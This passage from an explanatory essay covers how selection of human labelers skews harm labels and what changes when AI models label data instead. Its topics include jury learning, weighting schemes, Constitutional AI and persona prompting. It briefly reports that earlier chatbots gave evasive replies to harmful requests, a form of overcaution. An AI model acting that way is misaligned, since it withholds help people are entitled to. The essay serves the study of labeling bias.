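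*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compared jury learning with a newer system. The newer system was clearly better at predicting safety ratings and about as good on toxicity, and it took roughly half as long to train. Both took only a few hours to train, so the main expense is collecting enough labels from each person.

Researchers are extending the idea to chatbots. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes building a personal reward model for each labeler from shared components, then forming a jury from those models. Small groups are still hard to model. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) warns that a reward model trained on a minority's few comparisons can be extremely inaccurate, and proposes first learning common features from all labelers. But borrowing too much from the majority would make the minority's predicted views resemble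 the majority's.

Jury learning predicts each labeler's response separately, so it preserves disagreement within groups. A jury that used a single model to represent Black women would hide disagreement among them. Jury learning can show how often the verdict changes when different members of the same groups serve as jurors, but a developer who looks only at the final verdict will still miss this disagreement.

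The jury's main advantage in correcting for self-selection is that it can use past labels to identify sensitive labelers even when demographics don't. In the joke example, giving sensitive labelers five of the 12 seats would bring the expected rate to 52.5%. The developer would still need a random sample of the public to know that five is about the right number. The jury also can't include anyone who refused the work, and the most sensitive people in the pool may be less sensitive than those who stayed away.

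### Who chooses the weights

Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to design juries. Compared with the original labelers, the 16 usable juries had, on average, 2.9 times the share of non-White members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. The juries reversed 13.6% of an ordinary classifier's decisions, more often on comments the labelers disagreed about. The new decisions may have been better, but the study didn't test whether the moderators' communities preferred them.

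The 18 moderators in the study chose diverse juries but were themselves a narrow group, all between 18 and 34 years old. A developer could also use the system to exclude people whose objections are inconvenient. Gordon and colleagues warn that a platform could blame the jury for decisions that are the platform's responsibility. They recommend publishing the jury's composition so that outsiders can object to it.

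The choice of weights can even reverse a conclusion. When t'Serstevens and colleagues studied who shares false news, they found that Democrats were less likely to share it than the average user. When they counted only Republicans' judgments of what was false, Republicans were less likely to share it instead. But weighting labelers to match the population produced almost the same scores as giving the two parties equal influence, with a correlation of 0.98. A project can run the same comparison to find out which choices of weights matter before debating them.

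Statistics can't settle how much influence each group of labelers should have. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the central statistical challenge as deciding what to estimate when people disagree. If the labeler pool matches the population, a small group targeted by slurs has little influence over whether a slur is labeled harmful. Giving that group half the places in the pool overrides most other people. Either choice can be defensible, and the project team should explain its choice before seeing the results.

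### Reporting a range

If a project can't recruit the missing people, has no useful trait to weight by and never varied its offer, it can still report what different assumptions imply. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) makes the general point that, without further assumptions, a model can't learn anything about a group with no labels in its training data.

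In the joke example, 62% of people declined.

| Assumption about the people who declined | Population's rate |
|---|---|
| None | 18% to 80% |
| Their rate is within 10 points of the pool's | 40% to 53% |
| They are as strict as the pool, or up to 20 points stricter | 46% to 59% |
| They judge exactly as the pool does | 46% |

Most projects report only the last row, usually without mentioning the assumption. It is often more useful to calculate how different the people who declined would have to be to change the verdict. Here, a majority of the population would call the joke harmful if those people were about 6 points stricter than the pool. A gap that size is quite plausible, so the project shouldn't treat the joke as settled. For a text that 20% of the pool would call harmful, the people who declined would have to be about 48 points stricter, so the project can be fairly confident in its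 label.

A developer building a filter could train one classifier with its ordinary labels and another with labels weighted toward stricter labelers, then compare which new texts each one blocks. If both make the same decision on a text, the skew probably doesn't matter there. If they differ, the developer can send the text to a person for review or write a rule for that kind of content.

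## Replacing human labelers with AI labelers

All of these corrections start from labels supplied by people who agreed to do the work. A developer can instead have a language model label each text. This avoids losing labelers who turn the job down after a content warning or quit in the second month, and it spares people from reading the material.

Replacing human labelers with AI labelers removes the bias that opt-in rules and attrition would have caused in the pool of human labelers. Other choices about people remain, and some of them become more influential.

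| Source of selection | With human labelers | With AI labelers |
|---|---|---|
| Opting in and quitting | The pool loses people who find the material upsetting | No direct effect on the labels |
| Division of work | A few busy people can supply most labels | One model can supply all of them |
| Definition of harm | Written rules and each labeler's own judgment | Written rules and whatever the model learned in training |
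| Checking | Researchers compare labelers with themselves or with one another | A few people check a sample |

By the earlier formula, a dataset labeled by a single AI has one effective labeler. The model has learned from many people's writing, so its labels are probably less eccentric than one person's. But if it misjudges one kind of joke, it will tend to do so throughout the dataset.

### From written principles to harm labels

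The best-known method comes from Anthropic's paper *Constitutional AI*, in which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a chatbot to be harmless without asking anyone to label harmful replies. They wrote roughly ten principles in plain language, which they called a constitution, and used them in two stages.

1. Critique and revision. A chatbot trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harm, such as a request for help with hacking into a neighbor's wifi. The researchers had it criticize its own answer according to a randomly chosen principle and then rewrite the answer. After repeating this several times, they trained a model on the rewritten answers.
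2. AI feedback. The new chatbot wrote two replies to each harmful prompt. A model then read the prompt, both replies and a principle, and chose the reply that fitted the principle better. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, together with human comparisons of helpfulness, and used it for reinforcement learning.

Developers can replace tens of thousands of separate labels, which nobody can summarize as a whole, with ten principles that anyone can read. They can also change the definition of harm by editing a sentence and running the model again, without recruiting new labelers.

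Crowdworkers preferred the resulting chatbot to earlier ones trained on human harm labels. Part of the improvement may come from changed instructions. Earlier crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, but the researchers told the new crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies.

People also affected the result at other points. Crowdworkers had written the harmful prompts for Anthropic's earlier red teaming, so those prompts lacked any topics the crowdworkers avoided. The researchers themselves wrote the 438 comparisons they used to test whether models could recognize the better reply.

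### How far developers rely on AI labels

Developers now publish long documents that define acceptable behavior, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and the constitution Anthropic released for Claude in 2026. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues explain in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) that both people and models label data according to such policies, and that developers use the labels for training and testing.

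Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of this work models do. Roughly 50,000 people have access to Anthropic's feedback platforms, which shows that the company still collects human judgments on a large scale, but not how many of its harm labels come from models.

Researchers who build public safety tests are more open about how they divide the work between people and AI. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a test in South Asian languages, GPT-4o labeled chatbot replies and 18 bilingual people checked a 5% sample of 3,000. The model's agreement with them averaged 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The checkers all had to know English, which excludes many of the people who might use a chatbot in those languages.

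*AICompanionBench* (2026), which covers conversations with AI companions, relied on one trained annotator, who first labeled the conversations alone. Those labels had an agreement of 0.59 with the models' predictions. The annotator then revised them using the predictions as a reference. This may have corrected real mistakes, but the final labels are no longer an independent check on the models.

### Whose judgments AI labelers match

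AI labelers' agreement with people varies a lot between tasks. In *MME-Safety* (2026), GPT-4o's labels for harm severity matched the consensus of 35 annotators about 94% of the time. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), AI judges agreed with human raters 62% to 71% of the time overall, and less than 60% on self-harm.

DICES allows a closer comparison because it has many ratings per conversation. In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) had five models rate its 350 conversations. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the share of people who called each conversation unsafe. This was higher than the correlation for the median person (0.51) but lower than the correlation for the average rating of three randomly chosen people (0.72).

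GPT-4 labeled 27 conversations safe that most people labeled unsafe, and in 17 of them the chatbot had given harmless-looking advice on a sensitive matter such as health or money. It labeled 21 conversations unsafe that most people labeled safe, mostly because the chatbot had repeated a stereotype or failed to object to a hateful remark. Replacing people with GPT-4 would have made the labels stricter about prejudice and more lenient about advice, while barely changing the number of conversations labeled unsafe.

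Movva and colleagues found no significant difference in how well GPT-4 agreed with ten groups defined by race and gender, but the groups were too small to rule out a difference. GPT-4 also couldn't predict which of two racial groups would object more to a conversation.

Newer models still have trouble with some groups. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) replaced one of three people's ratings of each item with a model's rating and tested whether agreement fell by more than a small allowance. Human agreement on DICES was 0.20. The allowance was a tenth of the disagreement, or 0.08, so agreement could fall to 0.12 without exceeding the allowance.

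Four of the 11 models passed when the researchers drew raters from the whole pool and used each model's best prompt. When they repeated the test within 13 demographic groups, only Gemma-3-12B, a fairly small open model from Google, passed in all of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6 failed among Latinx raters. A model can also fail because the result is too uncertain, so these failures don't prove that the three match Latinx raters badly, but they do show that a model can pass with the whole pool without passing in every group.

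In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) looked for a default point of view in 23 open models. Each model rated how polite, intimate or offensive a text was on a five-point scale, without being told whose view to take. They then compared the probabilities each model gave the five ratings with the spread of ratings from each demographic group.

The models were closest to White and college-educated raters, and about equally close to men and women. Among models trained to follow instructions, the average gap in closeness between Black and White raters equaled moving about a fifth of the ratings by one point. The gap shrank when the researchers matched the number of raters per text. The paper is inconsistent about whether all or only most of these models were closer to White raters.

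### One good guess about a group

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for AI labelers in *From Fallback to Frontline*. They asked models to estimate what percentage of a group would find a comment toxic, then compared the estimates with ratings from at least 50 members of that group. For women, a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's labels.

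This works because a few labels give a poor estimate of a group's opinion. If 40% of women would call a comment toxic, the average label from four randomly chosen women would typically miss that figure by about 24 points. Many projects collect only three labels per text, so a model could improve on their current labels. With 100 women, the typical error would fall to about 5 points, whereas asking the same model again brought only modest gains.

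The advantage of AI labelers depends on the group. In Amin and colleagues' test with DICES, the model's error rose as groups became more specific, and was generally larger for less common racial groups. People also did better than most models at predicting where men and non-binary people would differ. Small groups are the hardest to recruit, so projects have the most reason to use models for them, but models are also least reliable for these groups.

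Asking models to reason before answering sometimes made the estimates worse. Amin and colleagues found that models tended to shift from estimating people's reactions to applying a definition of toxicity. That would help a developer who wants to apply a written policy, but not one who wants to know what people think.

### Assigning the model a persona

A developer might try to restore missing views through persona prompting, which means telling the model to answer as, say, a Black woman with a college degree. Occhipinti and colleagues found that this helped base models, which have learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. With instruction-tuned models, the kind most people use, it moved the ratings away from those of several groups it was supposed to represent.

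The damage was greatest for offensiveness. The next table shows how far each group's average rating was from the overall average, and how far the persona shifted the instruction-tuned models' ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | Real difference in offensiveness ratings | Change after assigning the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
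| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

Women's ratings were almost the same as everyone's, but the models' ratings under female personas made women seem considerably more easily offended. The models also exaggerated how much Black raters' ratings differed from everyone's. A project that used these personas to fill gaps in its labeler pool would add the models' stereotypes to its data.

Choosing the traits carefully may help. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tested five open models on five tasks, using every combination of the traits recorded for each task's raters. For toxicity, four of the models did best with one to three traits. The largest gain came from telling Mistral the rater's politics and whether they were LGBTQ, which raised its agreement with people from 0.276 to 0.323. The toxicity data include eight traits, which make 255 combinations, so the best one's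 lead may be partly luck. For offensiveness, most of the models did best with no persona.

*The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025) compared personas with individual human labelers. In a dataset of abuse aimed at chatbots, only two of the eight personas matched any labeler, and both of those personas were White women.

AI labelers whose ratings barely change across personas are also not necessarily fair. In *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) had three models rate the safety of prompts under different demographic descriptions. The ratings were consistent and changed little with the description, which the researchers take as a sign of robustness. But no people rated the prompts, so the stable ratings could instead mean that the models missed disagreements between real groups.

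### When AI labelers disagree with one another

A model can apply a rule more consistently than a tired person, but another model may apply the same rule differently. Oesterling and colleagues had five GPT and Qwen models label replies from the drugs and weapons part of BeaverTails as safe or unsafe. Each pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the samples, so choosing a different model could change up to one label in five, even on a subject that seems less subjective than offensive jokes.

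The same paper reports that earlier work found less disagreement among models than among people on safety tasks, and concludes that relabeling with different people would probably change even more. The two works it cites are weak support for this. The comparison by Movva and colleagues measured how closely models matched the average person, not how often they disagreed with one another. The other work covers sentiment, political leaning, emotional intensity and sarcasm rather than safety tasks.

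Less disagreement would not necessarily be an improvement either. Suppose there are 1,000 jokes like the one in the earlier example, each of which 46.3% of the pool would call harmful. With three human labels per joke, about 1,390 of the 3,000 labels would be "harmful", and a classifier trained on all 3,000 would estimate a probability of about 0.46. An AI labeler that always gave the pool's majority answer would supply no "harmful" labels, so the classifier's estimate would be close to zero. A filter that blocks anything above 0.3 would then let all the jokes through.

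Asking the model for a percentage, as Amin and colleagues did, keeps some of that information. Omar and colleagues also propose a version of their test that fails a model if its labels are much more consistent than people's, since such consistency can hide real differences of opinion.

### The people who still decide

The people who write the principles have the most direct influence. Oesterling and colleagues gave GPT-4o a short instruction to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another. Its labels followed each instruction closely enough that a simple model could identify the instruction from the labels. A crowdworker with an unusual view of weapons affects only their own labels, whereas someone who writes that view into the principles affects every label.

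Bai and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that they had chosen their principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way, and thought that a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop them. Anthropic tried this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. This produced the 75 rules that Sana and colleagues later used in their test of weighting. Roughly half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. A small model trained on the public's version showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's, and performed similarly in language and math. Because of this experiment, Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights to Claude's constitution.

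In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible replies to sensitive requests, and compared their rankings with its Model Spec. Participants mostly agreed with the document, and OpenAI revised some of the passages where they did not.

These exercises ask much less of people than a labeling job does, so they may reach people who would never take a job reading abuse for weeks. The participants still chose to take part, and the company decided which suggestions to adopt. People can also agree on a rule but disagree about what it means. Two people may both vote for "avoid offensive language" and then disagree about whether a chatbot may quote a slur in a history lesson.

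An AI labeler's point of view also depends on the people whose data trained it. Base models were even further from Black raters than instruction-tuned models were, so some of the default point of view probably comes from the pretraining text. Instruction tuning then changes it. Occhipinti and colleagues found that base models were generally closest to the oldest raters, while most instruction-tuned models were closest to the youngest. Developers have used paid labelers' work for instruction tuning, and none of the labelers who answered OpenAI's 2022 survey was 65 or older. Nobody has traced the shift toward younger raters to these labelers, but a narrow pool of labelers could still affect a project's data in this way after the project stops hiring people to label.

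People still have to check an AI labeler's labels, and they can also refuse or quit. In the joke example, suppose a developer is choosing between two AI labelers, one that calls the joke harmful and one that doesn't. In the population, 52% would agree with the first. But if the checkers come from the pool of people who accepted harmful work, 53.7% of them would agree with the second, and the developer would wrongly choose the second.

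AI labeling makes a better check affordable. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items are often enough for their test. A project that no longer pays people for weeks of labeling could use some of the savings to have a random sample of the public, including people who would refuse the full job, rate 100 of its milder texts. It would need at least three ratings per text from each group it wants to test separately.
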